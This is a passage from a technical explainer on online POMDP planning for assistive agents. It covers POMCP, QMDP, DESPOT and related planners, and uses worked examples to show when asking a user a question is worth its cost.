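5. If the history is new, add it to the tree and finish with a rollout, in which the assistant follows a simple fixed policy, such as acting at random, until the task ends.
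6. Add up the costs and update the averages of all the actions chosen in step 2.

The formula in step 2 is the upper-confidence rule, written here for costs. The part after the minus sign is large for actions the planner has rarely tried, so an action that did badly at first gets more chances. Suppose c is 4 and the planner has tried one action 92 times, at an average cost of 10, and another 8 times, at an average of 12. Their scores are 9.1 and 9.0, so the planner tries the second action again.

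Step 3 requires only a program that can simulate the user's responses. The builder does not have to specify the probability of every response, so a short script is enough for a user model.

### One action for every goal that shares a history

Each simulation has a known goal, as does each of QMDP's calculations. Unlike QMDP, POMCP builds a tree that branches only on what the assistant would see, not on the goal.

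In the drinks example, some simulations begin by serving tea. The user wants coffee in half of these, but doesn't react in any of them, so they all reach the same history. The planner must therefore pick the same next drink for both kinds of user, and that drink has a cost of 0 in half of the simulations and 4 in the other half. QMDP would count a cost of 0 here because it lets the assistant choose a different drink for each goal.

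A question splits the simulations into one branch where the user says "tea" and another where the user says "coffee". Every simulated user on the "tea" branch wants tea, so serving tea there carries no penalty, and the planner can find this out by simulating it.

Tree search also handles unreliable answers. If the answer is right only 55 percent of the time, 45 percent of the simulated users on the "tea" branch really want coffee. The average penalty for serving tea is then 1.8, compared with 2 without the answer. The answer reduces the penalty by 0.2 per serving, or 1 over five servings, which is less than the 1.5 penalty for asking. QMDP kept asking that question, but a tree search with enough simulations doesn't. Tree search also solves the traveler's problem, because all the simulations that take road B meet at the fork, where turning left and turning right each lead to the bus in half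 of them.

### Asking overtakes serving

At first, POMCP also undervalues asking in the drinks example. Suppose the rollouts serve drinks at random. A random drink costs 2 on average, so serving one now and leaving the other four to the rollout costs about 10. Asking costs 3, and the rollout then serves five random drinks whatever the answer, for a total of 13.

The estimate improves as the tree grows beyond the user's answer. The table shows the simulations in which the assistant asks and the user says "tea". To keep the arithmetic simple, every rollout has exactly the average cost, c is 4, the assistant can ask only once, and the planner tries tea before coffee when it has tried neither.

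| Visit | Drinks chosen in the tree | Drinks left to the rollout | Total cost | Average so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 5 | 13 | 13 |
| 2 | tea | 4 | 11 | 12 |
| 3 | coffee | 4 | 15 | 13 |
| 4 | tea, tea | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| 5 | tea, coffee | 3 | 13 | 12.2 |
| 6 | tea, tea, tea | 2 | 7 | 11.3 |
| 7 | tea, tea, coffee | 2 | 11 | 11.3 |
| 8 | tea four times | 1 | 5 | 10.5 |
| 9 | tea three times, coffee | 1 | 9 | 10.3 |
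| 10 | tea five times | 0 | 3 | 9.6 |

On the tenth visit the average drops below 10. The "coffee" branch develops in the same way, so asking looks better than serving after about 20 simulations that start with a question. Reaching that point takes a few hundred simulations in all, because the upper-confidence rule tries asking less often while serving looks better. Silver and Veness could run hundreds of thousands of simulations per second, so this would take around a thousandth of a second.

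The average for asking then keeps falling toward 3 as the high-cost early visits make up a smaller share of the total. The average for serving also falls, but only toward 5, the cost of serving one drink as a guess and then asking.

### Acting and updating the belief

When time runs out, the assistant takes the action with the lowest average, ignoring the exploration term. It then observes the user's actual response, moves to the matching branch of the tree and discards the rest. The averages in that branch are still valid, so the next search reuses them.

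POMCP stores the belief as a set of particles, each of which is one possible goal and situation. To update the belief, the planner draws particles, simulates the user's response to the action just taken, and keeps the particles whose simulated response matches the real one. In the joystick example, suppose 500 particles have the cup as the goal and 500 have the box. The user pushes left, which has probability 0.665 under the user model if the goal is the cup and 0.090 if it is the box. About 333 cup particles and 45 box particles survive, so the probability of the cup is 0.88, the same value Bayes' rule gave.

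This method is weakest when the user does something to which the user model assigns very low probability. Few particles then match, and a goal that loses its last particle cannot come back. Silver and Veness add slightly altered copies of existing particles to prevent this. An assistant that has a short list of goals and can observe everything else can instead apply Bayes' rule and sample each simulation's goal from the posterior. Particles are more useful when the user model can generate responses but not give their probabilities, or when other things are hidden besides the goal.

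Silver and Veness prove that, if the belief is correct and c suits the problem, the estimates converge to the optimal values. The bias shrinks in proportion to log N / N, where N is the number of visits to a history. This result doesn't guarantee a good choice after one second of search.

Silver and Veness's tests suggest that POMCP can perform well. In one test, a rover on an 11-by-11 grid had to find out which of 11 rocks were worth sampling. POMCP scored 20.0 on average with one second of planning per move. SARSOP, a leading solver, scored 21.6, but it had the full probability tables and about 1,000 seconds to plan in advance. A planner that ran rollouts without building a tree scored 8.7. In Battleship, however, the tree added little to the rollouts. Silver and Veness attribute this to small differences between the actions and large swings in the results.

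### A sidekick that asks early

Macindoe turned to POMCP after one-step lookahead had left the sidekick in Cops and Robbers asking the same question forever. The sidekick played 100 games with POMCP on each map from the earlier experiment, using 50,000 simulations per decision. On the four maps with one-way doors, it consistently asked within its first four moves which robber the human was chasing, and it responded well from then on. Overall, the POMCP sidekick caught robbers faster than the QMDP sidekick.

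That comparison favors POMCP, though, because its user model chose moves in the same way as the program that played the human, while QMDP's user model was less accurate. Macindoe also tested two versions of POMCP that could not ask questions, which helps to separate the effect of asking questions from the effect of a more accurate user model.

The version that kept the accurate user model did only slightly worse than the full planner on most maps. It had to either wait for the human's moves to reveal the target or commit early. On the fifth map, where waiting had led QMDP into a long chase, it usually guessed at a door, and its results were worse and more variable. The other version used the same kind of user model as QMDP and behaved much like QMDP on most maps. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from the better user model, and the questions helped mainly where waiting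 did a lot of harm.

Tree search also made possible a new kind of game, Hidden Gold, in which two pirates look for treasure using an unreliable map. The sidekick doesn't know where the gold is or which spot the human will search next, and it can shout "Yarr!" to signal a find. Macindoe could not build a QMDP-style planner for this game, so the comparison was between POMCP and a hand-written rule. POMCP was clearly better on one of the four maps, where it planned an efficient route past two possible sites, and performed about as well as the rule on the others.

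### The price of a decision

The earlier planners chose each move in under 20 milliseconds. On the five small maps, POMCP took 1.4 seconds on average with questions and 1.9 seconds without them. With the QMDP-style user model it took 8.9 seconds, probably because its simulations seldom ended early in a catch. In the ghost-hunting game, where mistakes are easy to undo, POMCP did no better than QMDP and averaged 6 seconds on one map and 13 on the other. Macindoe ran these tests on a 2.3 GHz laptop-class processor and notes that commercial games allow a few milliseconds.

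Computation time grows in proportion to the number of simulations, but play improves much more slowly. On a larger map, each tenfold increase in simulations reduced the number of moves needed to catch a robber by roughly the same amount, until the number of moves leveled off.

The largest map had about 4.5 trillion combinations of positions. Catching the farthest robber there takes at least 72 moves, and the sidekick never did it, even with 100,000 simulations and 31 seconds per decision. It caught the nearest robber in 73 moves on average, when 46 would have been enough. The only reward comes from a catch, so if hardly any simulations reach one, the average rewards for different moves barely differ and the planner has little basis for choosing between them. *POrTAL* (2025), which uses POMCP's way of building a tree in a robot planner, lists the same weakness, along with the effort POMCP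 spends trying every option whenever it reaches a new part of the tree.

Running several searches in parallel helps a little. For a nearby robber on the smaller of the two large maps, averaging the results of two searches of 2,048 simulations each led to a catch in 28.7 moves, compared with 32.3 for a single search of 4,096. For the farthest robber on that map, the gains were mostly noise, since extra shallow searches do not look any further ahead.

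These times would be acceptable for an assistant whose tasks are short and whose user pauses between steps, but too long for a robot arm that picks a movement every 20 milliseconds. The arm could still run a tree search in the background to decide whether to ask a question.

### When the user model is wrong

The version with the QMDP-style user model did very badly on the second map, much worse than QMDP itself. Its model assumed that the human plans jointly with the sidekick. In the best joint plans for two of the robbers, the human stands still at first while the sidekick drives the robber closer. The planner therefore took any movement as a sign that the human was after the blue robber. But the simulated human always headed straight for its target, so the sidekick drew the wrong conclusion, went through the western door and got stuck.

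Two other assumptions made the door look safer than it was. In the planner's model, the human would notice the sidekick's position and drive the right robber toward it. The human might also switch to the blue robber later, which would have made the door a good choice. QMDP's stored costs were based on a human who never switched, so QMDP treated entering the door as a serious commitment and kept the sidekick out.

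The drinks example shows how such an error affects the decision to ask. In the version where each serving reveals the preference with probability f, an assistant that believes f is 0.75 expects to lose 2.7 by never asking. This is less than the penalty of 3 for a question, so it serves and waits for a reaction. If f is really 0.1, it loses 8.2 on average, which is 5.2 more than if it had asked at once. Underestimating f does much less harm. An assistant that believes f is 0.1 when it is really 0.75 asks at once and loses 3, which is 0.3 more than it would have lost on average by waiting.

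More simulations do not help, because they only improve the estimate of which plan is best under the wrong model of the user. It is better to treat the kind of user as hidden too, and to draw it along with the goal in step 1. If the assistant considers the two values of f equally likely, never asking has an expected loss of 5.4, so it asks. Macindoe suggests a similar approach for Cops and Robbers, with a cooperative and a shortsighted version of the human for each target, but warns that the larger set of possibilities could make the particles less accurate.

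### Users who know the assistant is learning

So far the user has followed a fixed model for each goal. A user who knows that the assistant is learning may act differently, for instance by choosing the move that reveals the goal most clearly. In such an assistance game, the user's best move depends on how the assistant will respond, and the assistant's best response depends on why the user made the move.

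Earlier work had turned this game into a POMDP in which each action combines a move for the assistant with a rule that gives the user's move for every goal. There are far too many such rules. With five possible user moves and four possible goals, there are 5⁴ = 625 rules, and combining these with five assistant moves gives 3,125 actions to compare at every step.

Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduce the 3,125 to five. Their planner works backward from the end of the task. When it evaluates a plan for the assistant, it has already worked out how the assistant would continue after each user move, and what that would cost for each goal. The user knows the goal, so the planner can look up the user's best move. Let σ be a plan that starts with action a and continues with plan σ(u) if the user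 does u. For a user with goal g, the cost of doing u is then

Q(x, u, g) = expected V(x′, g) under plan σ(u)

and the cost of the whole plan for that goal is

V(x, g) under plan σ = C(x, a, g) + Σ π(u | Q) · Q(x, u, g)

where the sum runs over the user's moves. A perfectly rational user always picks the move with the lowest Q. The method also works for a Boltzmann user, or any other whose choices depend only on these costs. Malik and colleagues prove that the change keeps the solution optimal and cuts the work per step by a factor equal to the number of rules.

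The test was a cooking task in which a person and a robot each add one ingredient or none at every step, and only the person knows the recipe. With two ingredients and three recipes, the standard method took 395 seconds and the new method took 0.11 seconds, about 3,500 times faster. With four recipes, the standard method ran out of memory, while the new one solved the task with six recipes in 0.3 seconds. With three ingredients, the standard method failed to finish in two hours, and the new one took five seconds.

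For larger problems, they changed POMCP in a similar way. At each point where the user moves, the planner keeps a separate average for every combination of user move and goal. A simulation with goal g uses the averages for g to choose the user's move, so the simulated user and the assistant learn to work with each other. With 30,000 simulations and two recipes, this was the only one of three tree searches that could solve the games with six or seven ingredients. One of the games it solved had about 10 billion states. With four ingredients and four recipes, where a correct dish earns 1, it averaged 0.63 and ordinary POMCP averaged 0.43, though results varied widely between runs.

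In these solutions, a move can be worth making purely for the information it gives the partner. A sandwich needs two slices of bread and one portion of meat, and a soup needs one slice of bread, one portion of meat and two tomatoes. The robot starts with meat. A user who wants soup then adds tomatoes. A user who wants a sandwich does nothing, although adding bread would be useful, because bread goes into both dishes and could mislead the robot. Doing nothing shows that the user wants a sandwich, since a user who wanted soup would have added tomatoes.

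### Whether to expect teaching

The robot interprets that pause correctly only if the user is trying to teach it. Malik and colleagues measured how often simulated pairs made the right dish when the robot's idea of the user could be wrong. Here are two of the robots they tested in a game with three ingredients and four recipes.

| Actual user | Robot expects a rational teacher | Robot expects a noisy user who isn't teaching |
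|---|---|---|
| Rational, teaching | 100% | 75% |
| Noisy, teaching | 96% | 75% |
| Rational, not teaching | 74% | 67% |
| Noisy, not teaching | 36% | 48% |

The user's behavior mattered more than the robot's expectations. In a pilot study with 12 people, a robot that expected people to teach it did significantly better than one that didn't when there were five possible recipes, but not when there were fewer. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the robot that expected teaching. However, the researchers had told them which robot that was, and users at home would have to work this out themselves.

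Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, argue that it is safer for a robot not to expect its user to teach it. They compare a "literal" robot, which plans for a user who just pursues the goal, with one that plans for a teacher. With a user who isn't teaching, no robot can do better than the literal one. If that user starts to teach the literal robot, the result can't get worse. So the literal robot does at least as well with a user who teaches as the other robot does with a user who doesn't.

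They also used demonstrations from 60 people who moved through a grid of colored tiles, some of them harmful. The robot had to infer from these demonstrations which colors were safe. The literal robot did at least as well even when people had been trying to teach, although the difference was not significant. Milli and Dragan attribute this to people varying in how much they teach, so that a robot that assumes they are teaching draws conclusions that are too strong. Estimating how much each person was teaching did not fix the problem.

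*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* takes the other side, arguing that a robot that expects teaching gives users more control, even if it is wrong about them, because it reacts more strongly to what they do. In its main example, a person and a robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more. The target is either a flat shape, which needs both new blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top, in either order.

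Suppose the robot gives the flat shape a probability of 0.25, and the user puts a block at the side. A literal robot reasons that a user who wants the tall shape would do this half the time, so it raises the probability of the flat shape to only 0.4 and puts its own block on top. A user who wants the flat shape has no move that would prevent this. A robot that expects the user to teach it reasons that a user who wanted the tall shape would have started at the top, since that takes no extra effort and avoids confusion. It concludes that the user wants the flat shape and builds it.

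In games like this one, where each goal has its own move that reveals it and the user loses nothing by making that move, QMDP's central assumption holds, so a calculation much like QMDP's gives the optimal plan without tree search. Outside such games, according to the paper, planning over beliefs is still too slow to run during an interaction, even with the reductions in computation that Malik and colleagues achieved.

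In the block example, the literal robot builds the wrong shape for the 25 percent of users who want the flat one, whether or not they teach. The robot that expects teaching makes no mistakes with users who teach. Among users who don't, it builds the wrong shape for half of those who want the tall one, or 37.5 percent of all users who don't teach. It is therefore the better choice if more than a third of users teach, or if users who get the wrong shape once will learn to start with the other block.

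## How tree search can lose the value of information again

POMCP gives an answer its full value only if simulated users with different goals share a branch of the tree until something reveals the goal. If anything else separates them, such as readings from a very precise sensor, the planner can pick the right action for each, as QMDP does, and asking looks pointless again. Questions can also look worthless if the tree stops too soon or the belief no longer includes one of the possible goals.

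### Readings that never repeat

The joystick in the earlier example had three positions, but a real one reports how far the user has pushed it along each axis, and it hardly ever gives the same reading twice. POMCP adds a new branch for every new reading, so each simulation gets its own branch and the tree never grows past its first layer.

The usual remedy is progressive widening, which limits the number of branches. After N simulations of an action, the planner allows about k · N^α different responses, where k and α are constants chosen by the builder. Once it reaches the limit, it sends later simulations down existing branches, so the tree can grow deeper.

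But each branch began with one simulated user, so its particle set contains one goal. Every later simulation that takes the branch draws its state from that set and gets the same goal, so the search then plans as if the user's goal were known.

Suppose the assistant in the drinks example also reads a thermometer after each serving, which gives the room temperature to many decimal places. The temperature has nothing to do with the user's preference, so Bayes' rule leaves the belief at 0.5. In the tree, however, each reading leads to a branch with a single simulated user, and the search finds the right drink for that user. The search's estimates are then the same as QMDP's, so the assistant never asks.

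A builder can test for this by adding a random number to every observation and running the planner again. If the assistant stops asking questions, the tree search is treating the random numbers as evidence.

Digital sensors have the same problem. A joystick with 100 positions on each axis has 10,000 possible readings. If all were equally likely, 1,000 simulations of one action would leave about 90 percent of the simulated users alone on their branches.

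### Converging on the QMDP values

More computing time doesn't help. Sunberg and Kochenderfer (2017), in *Online algorithms for POMDPs with continuous state, action, and observation spaces*, prove that a slightly modified POMCP with progressive widening converges to the QMDP values. The theorem covers problems with a limited number of steps and continuous states and observations, where no single reading has a positive probability. It also requires the planner to have some chance of trying a nearly optimal action. After n simulations, for every action,

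distance between the tree's estimate and the QMDP estimate ≤ C / n^(1/(10d − 7))

where d is the maximum depth of the search and C is a constant. The probability that this holds approaches 1 very quickly as n grows.

The proof compares the search with a search of a second problem, in which everything is visible except at the start. The second problem has one extra state, which stands for the current belief. Acting in that state draws a goal from the belief, and the planner sees the goal from then on. QMDP makes the same assumption, so the action values in the extra state are the QMDP values. Because readings never repeat, each history in the original tree corresponds to a single state, and the reading is only a label for that state. The two searches therefore do the same thing, and an existing theorem shows that the search of the second problem converges.

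The guaranteed convergence rate is slow. With d = 2, halving the bound takes 2¹³ = 8,192 times as many simulations. Convergence can be much faster in practice. Sunberg and Kochenderfer found QMDP-like behavior with one second of planning per move. A builder who has stored the QMDP costs can check for this behavior by running more simulations. If the tree's estimates move toward those costs even though the goal should still be uncertain, single-goal branches are a likely cause.

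### Weighting the simulated users

The same paper introduces two planners, POMCPOW and PFT-DPW, that keep several possible states on each branch and weight each state by how well it explains the reading.

Suppose joystick readings are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and average −1 for a user who wants the cup, on the left, and 1 for a user who wants the box. A simulated cup user produces a reading of −0.3. With progressive widening alone, the new branch contains only this user, so the cup has a probability of 1. But a box user is 0.55 times as likely to produce that reading, so the correct probability is 1 / 1.55 = 0.65.

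POMCPOW builds each branch's belief gradually. Once an action has reached its branch limit, the planner simulates a new response, discards the resulting reading and picks an existing branch. It adds the new state to that branch, weighted by how likely the state was to produce the branch's reading, then draws a state from the weighted set to continue from. A box user can therefore be added to a branch created for a cup user. The most visited branches get the most detailed beliefs.

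PFT-DPW instead gives every new branch a full set of particles. Each simulation takes more computation, but the branch's belief is usable from the first visit.

Both planners need a user model that can give the likelihood of a reading, as the Boltzmann model can. A script that only generates responses is no longer enough. If the goal comes from a short list and nothing else is hidden, a builder can store the exact probability of each goal on every branch. In the thermometer example, either kind of weighting keeps the probabilities of tea and coffee at 0.5 each, because every temperature is equally likely whichever drink the user wants.

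Sunberg and Kochenderfer compared the planners on five problems, with one second of planning per step. The table gives average rewards, so higher is better.

| Problem | POMCPOW | PFT-DPW | POMCP with widening | QMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light Dark | 56.1 | 57.2 | −7.3 | −6.4 |
| Sub Hunt | 69.2 | 77.4 | 28.3 | 28.0 |
| Van der Pol Tag | 29.3 | 27.2 | 16.4 | not tested |
| Laser Tag | −10.3 | −11.1 | −10.6 | −10.5 |
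| Multilane | 30.9 | 21.4 | 29.6 | not tested |

In Light Dark, an agent on a number line has to stop at zero, but it can see its position clearly only near 10. It should go near 10 first, but QMDP sends it straight to zero. In Sub Hunt, a submarine can find its target with active sonar, but the sonar alerts the target and makes it harder to hit. The weighted planners did far better on both problems.

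They gained little or nothing on Laser Tag and Multilane. In Laser Tag, a robot chases a target and gets range readings after every move, and QMDP did about as well as POMCPOW. In Multilane, a car has to change lanes three times among drivers whose driving styles are hidden. Of the five problems, this is the closest to assistance, because the car learns about the drivers by watching them. Sunberg and Kochenderfer explain that the car never has to consider giving up reward to gather information, so a QMDP solution is good enough. DESPOT scored highest on Multilane, with 36.0, although it also puts one particle on each branch when readings are continuous.

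Weighting doesn't guarantee a better result in limited time either. *Online Planning for Constrained POMDPs with Continuous Spaces through Dual Ascent* (Jamgochian, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2022) repeated the comparison with strict limits on certain costs. In its Light Dark problem, the single-particle planner scored −6.5, while its versions of POMCPOW and PFT-DPW scored 17.1 and 51.9. But in Van der Pol Tag, where an agent tries to intercept a moving target, the single-particle planner scored 12.5 and the PFT-DPW version scored −0.6.

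### Rounding the readings

A builder can also round the readings so that simulated users share branches. In Light Dark, ordinary POMCP with rounded readings scored 61.1, more than any other planner. In Sub Hunt, where each observation contains eight sonar readings, no level of rounding worked. Halving the rounding interval doubles the number of branches when an observation contains one reading, but multiplies it by 256 when it contains eight. A joystick has only two axes, so the number is multiplied by four, and rounding is worth trying there.

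*Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) presents a planner, Voro-POMCPOW, that forms the groups during the search. It assigns each new reading to the nearest stored reading and stores more readings as the search goes on. One part of its error bound shrinks with more simulations, and another shrinks with more groups. But with a fixed number of simulations, more groups mean fewer simulated users in each.

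It is the first guarantee of this kind for a finite number of simulations with continuous observations, but it is too loose to be of much use. In a three-step test where the total reward had to lie between 0 and 2.85, the bound after 5,000 simulations allowed an error of 2.02 at 90 percent confidence. The planner scored about the same as POMCPOW. *Voronoi Progressive Widening* (Lim, Tomlin and Sunberg, 2020) also proves convergence for a planner that weights its particles, but describes that planner as practical only for very small problems.

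### Where the tree stops

Even with correct beliefs, the tree must be deep enough to include the decisions that the answer improves. In the drinks example with random rollouts, the estimate for asking first starts at 13, compared with 10 for serving, and falls by 2 with each decision that the tree adds after the answer.

The table shows how the estimates change with depth if the search always finds the best choices inside the tree. It also shows what happens if the planner uses the QMDP estimate instead of a rollout.

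| Decisions in the tree after the first | Ask, random rollout | Serve, random rollout | Ask, QMDP estimate | Serve, QMDP estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| 1 | 11 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | 9 | 10 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 7 | 9 | 3 | 5 |
| 5 | 3 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

With random rollouts, the planner chooses to ask only when the tree contains at least two decisions after the answer. The rollouts underestimate the value of asking, while QMDP overestimates the value of serving. Both errors understate the value of the answer, although QMDP does much less harm here.

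A rollout can also easily misuse the goal that every simulation carries, by reading it and always serving the right drink. The estimates are then 2 for serving and 3 for asking, as in plain QMDP. Rollouts that use the hidden state can still be useful when information is easy to get. Sunberg and Kochenderfer say they explain why POMCP scored better on Laser Tag than in an earlier study. When questions matter, a rollout that serves the drink the user named is safer, because it uses only the history. It also gives asking the correct estimate of 3 immediately.

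A builder can run the planner with two or three different rollouts. If the decision to ask changes with the rollout, the tree isn't deep enough to determine whether asking is worthwhile.

### Estimating the cost of a detour

When information is several steps away, the planner needs a heuristic estimate that includes the steps to reach it. *Heuristics for Partially Observable Stochastic Contingent Planning* (Shani, 2024) develops one for a planner that runs before execution begins. This planner repeatedly simulates a path from the initial belief to the end of the task and improves its cost estimates for the beliefs along the way. The heuristic supplies the starting estimate for each new belief.

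Shani's method looks for a simplified plan that would work if the most likely state were the true one. The plan may include an action only if its preconditions hold in every state that is still possible. A sensing action rules out the states that would have given a different reading. To keep the search easy, the method assumes that anything that becomes true stays true. It then counts the actions in the plan.

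Suppose the assistant is at the counter and may serve only after reading the order on a board two steps away, and reading takes one action. The real plan takes six actions: two steps out, reading, two steps back and serving. Shani's method counts four. It leaves out the two steps back because it treats the assistant as still being at the counter after it has left. An estimate based on known goals counts only one action, serving.

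Shani compared the heuristic with the average cost of the known-state solutions, which Shani calls QMDP and which corresponds to the looser MDP approximation. In one problem, an agent crossed a maze where some passages were hard to get through, and it could visit lookout points to find out which. On the larger version, the planner took 3.8 seconds and 235 simulated paths with Shani's heuristic, compared with 53.7 seconds and 10,680 paths with QMDP. In another problem, a game, the agent has to sense monsters from several places. On the largest version, the planner took 37 seconds with Shani's heuristic and 247 seconds with QMDP.

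QMDP was much faster than Shani's heuristic when the agent could sense nearby walls without a detour, taking 0.12 seconds on one such problem compared with 10.1 seconds. These times leave out most of the work of solving the known-state problem for QMDP.

In these tests, the planner had up to five minutes to recover from a poor starting estimate. An assistant that has to act after a second may not recover in time. Shani reports that attempts to use similar heuristics in POMCP scaled only to tiny problems of this kind. The method also penalizes every action equally and assumes that sensing gives definite readings, so it would be a poor fit for a user whose joystick input is noisy.

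### Complete plans in place of rollouts

*POrTAL* also reaches deep into the tree, but does so by adding a complete plan as a single branch. It draws a possible state from the belief and uses an ordinary planner to find a plan for that state. It then works out what the robot would observe while following the plan if other states were true. It marks each point where an observation would contradict the plan and gives those points priority for new plans.

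In the tests, simulated robots had to find objects or people in an office or on two floors joined by an elevator. When some locations were much more likely than others, *POrTAL* with four seconds per action needed fewer steps than POMCP with 16, even though POMCP got extra rewards for sensing and for reaching subgoals. POMCP did better in some cases with many equally likely locations.

These plans can produce useful information as a by-product. If a cup is probably on a desk but might be in the kitchen, a plan for the kitchen case can show that it is worth looking there on the way. But an action enters the tree only if it appears in at least one of the plans. In the drinks example, a plan for a tea drinker serves five teas and a plan for a coffee drinker serves five coffees, so asking would never enter *POrTAL*'s tree. A builder could fix this by making knowledge of the order a precondition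 for serving, but the assistant would then ask even when a guess was good enough.

### DESPOT and its fixed futures

*DESPOT* (Ye, Somani and colleagues, 2016) limits the tree by choosing a set of possible futures, called scenarios, in advance. Each scenario has a starting state and a list of random numbers that decide every later chance event. Hindsight optimization solves each scenario separately, but DESPOT puts them all in one tree, so scenarios with the same history have to share the next action.

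With three actions, 100 possible responses and five steps, a full tree has about 2.4 trillion branches at the bottom. With 500 scenarios, DESPOT's tree has at most 121,500. But if responses never repeat, each scenario has its own history after the first response, and DESPOT turns into hindsight optimization. This explains its score of −6.8 on Light Dark, which is close to QMDP's.

DESPOT also makes good use of the two errors at the edge of the tree. It gets an optimistic estimate from known-state solutions and a cautious one from a simple default policy, then searches where the two are far apart. In the drinks example, if the default policy serves at random, the range starts at 3 to 13 for asking and 2 to 10 for serving. Neither action is clearly better, so the search continues. If the default policy serves the most likely drink, the range for asking shrinks to exactly 3.

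With few scenarios, a plan can overfit to their random numbers. To prevent this, DESPOT adds a penalty λ for every decision in the plan that goes beyond the default policy. This can discourage questions, because different answers need different plans. Suppose the default is to serve tea. A plan that asks first then has six extra decisions: asking the question, and serving coffee five times to users who want it. The plan saves 7, so DESPOT asks only if λ is below 7/6 (about 1.17). Ye and colleagues chose λ from values between 0 and 10 by testing each on training runs. A builder who does the same should include problems in which asking is worthwhile.

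DESPOT scored higher than POMCP on all seven of Ye and colleagues' test problems, with one second per move. On the rover problem with 11 rocks, DESPOT scored 21.8 and POMCP scored 18.1, although Silver and Veness had reported 20.0 for POMCP. The widest relative gap was on a ten-state problem about crossing a bridge in the dark, which Ye and colleagues designed to expose a weakness of POMCP's upper-confidence rule. In the worst case, the rule can take an extremely long time to return to a good action that looked bad at first. Asking a question is often such an action, as the drinks example showed.

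### When a goal disappears from the belief

A planner also stops asking if all its particles have the same goal. Suppose 500 particles have the cup as the goal and 500 have the box, and the planner doesn't replace the ones it discards. The user wants the box but pushes left three times to get around a bottle that the user model leaves out. After each push, the planner keeps only 9 percent of the box particles, which leaves about 45 after the first push and 4 after the second. The chance that none is left after the third is 69 percent.

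Bayes' rule would still give the box a probability of 0.0025, and four pushes to the right would raise it to 0.88. A planner with no box particles can't recover this way. It also gains nothing by asking, because the answer can't change its plan. Refilling the set to 1,000 particles after every push only delays the problem by about one push.

Adding slightly altered copies of the surviving particles works for a robot's position but not for a goal, because a goal such as wanting tea has no slightly altered version. After each push, the planner can instead replace 1 percent of the particles with goals drawn from the original list. Three pushes to the right are then enough to make the box more likely than the cup again. However, the planner always remains slightly unsure of the goal, which can make it ask repeated questions, like Macindoe's sidekick.

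Goals can also go missing from branches of the tree. Sunberg and Kochenderfer used 20 particles per branch for PFT-DPW in the four problems for which they list settings. A goal with a probability of 0.05 has a 36 percent chance of being absent from a set of 20 particles. If a mistake about that goal would be very harmful, avoiding the mistake may be the main reason to ask, but the planner won't account for it on branches where the goal is absent. A builder can record how often a branch contains fewer goals than the exact belief would.

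### Breadth, depth and time

All these planners divide a limited number of simulations among trying more actions, distinguishing more responses, looking further ahead and reducing noise. In the version of the drinks example with the order on a board, using random rollouts and a penalty of 1.2 per step, the tree must cover seven actions (four steps of walking and three drinks) before the trip looks worthwhile.

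A planner that chooses among three actions at each step has 2,187 possible sequences of seven actions. If it also distinguishes two responses after each action, there are 279,936 histories, and with eight responses there are 4.6 billion. Macindoe's sidekick ran about 36,000 simulations per second when it was allowed to ask questions. At that rate, a planner could run about 700 in the 20 milliseconds that a robot arm has for each movement. POMCP doesn't need to try every history, but it gives few simulations to a walk that looks like a waste of effort until the last few steps.

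Noise also increases the number of simulations needed. Serving tea five times loses either 0 or 20, so the average of 100 simulations has a standard error of 1. This error is as large as the difference between asking and serving when the tree has two decisions after the answer. *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) notes that the estimates vary especially widely when many things are hidden.

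Sunberg and Kochenderfer got good results by distinguishing only a few responses per action. They set k between 2 and 8 and made α so small that the limit barely grew. With their POMCPOW settings for Laser Tag, the limit rises from four branches to about six after a million visits.

In *Leveraging the Value of Information in POMDP Planning*, Laouar, Ho and Sunberg (2026) present VOIMCP, a planner with two versions of each action. The first creates a branch for each response, and the second ignores the response and creates a single branch. VOIMCP reduces the estimated reward of the first version by a fixed percentage, so the search distinguishes responses only when doing so seems worthwhile. For example, on the way to the board, it could ignore all responses until the assistant reached the order.

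With 100 to 1,000 simulations per decision, VOIMCP scored higher than ordinary tree search on three problems with many possible observations. A planner with a bonus for informative observations did worst on all three. On two of them, it scored lower than a planner that ignored every observation, which supports the earlier case against entropy bonuses.

However, VOIMCP can also undervalue a question. In the drinks example, asking and ignoring the answer has an estimated loss of 13 with random rollouts. Asking and listening has the same estimate until the tree grows beyond the answer. A 10 percent penalty on listening raises its estimated loss to 14.3, so the planner initially favors ignoring the answer. Laouar and colleagues warn that when information is valuable but the search is slow to reveal this, the planner may keep choosing to ignore the information. They also describe a version whose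 penalty shrinks as the search continues, which converges to the optimal values.

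## When there are too many goals to list

QMDP solves one planning problem for each goal, and POMCP needs particles that include the user's goal. Neither method is possible when a goal consists of many separate choices, because each extra choice multiplies the number of goals.

Suppose the assistant in the drinks example serves 20 regular guests, each of whom always wants tea or always wants coffee. There are about a million possible combinations of preferences, and with 40 guests there are about a trillion. QMDP would need a stored solution for each combination. POMCP with 1,000 particles covers less than 0.1 percent of the million combinations. Learning one guest's preference rules out about half of the remaining particles, so after ten guests about one is left. That particle specifies a drink for each of the other ten guests, so the planner calculates no benefit from asking them.

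If the guests' tastes are unrelated, an assistant can keep 20 separate probabilities and solve 20 small problems. Most large goals don't divide up so easily. If someone building a house has laid three stone blocks in a row, the fourth is probably stone too, and an assistant that tracked each block separately would ignore that evidence. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues instead train a neural network to predict the whole goal from everything that has happened so far, and run a tree search on its predictions.

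### Building an unknown house

The test is the Minecraft Building Assistance Game, based on the block-building video game. A user and an assistant share a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 cells, and each cell holds one of ten block types, counting air. Only the user can see the plan of the house. The plans come from an earlier project in which people built any house they liked, and the test houses differ from the training houses.

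There are about 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses. If each block the user placed ruled out nine in ten of the remaining particles, a million particles would run out after about six blocks.

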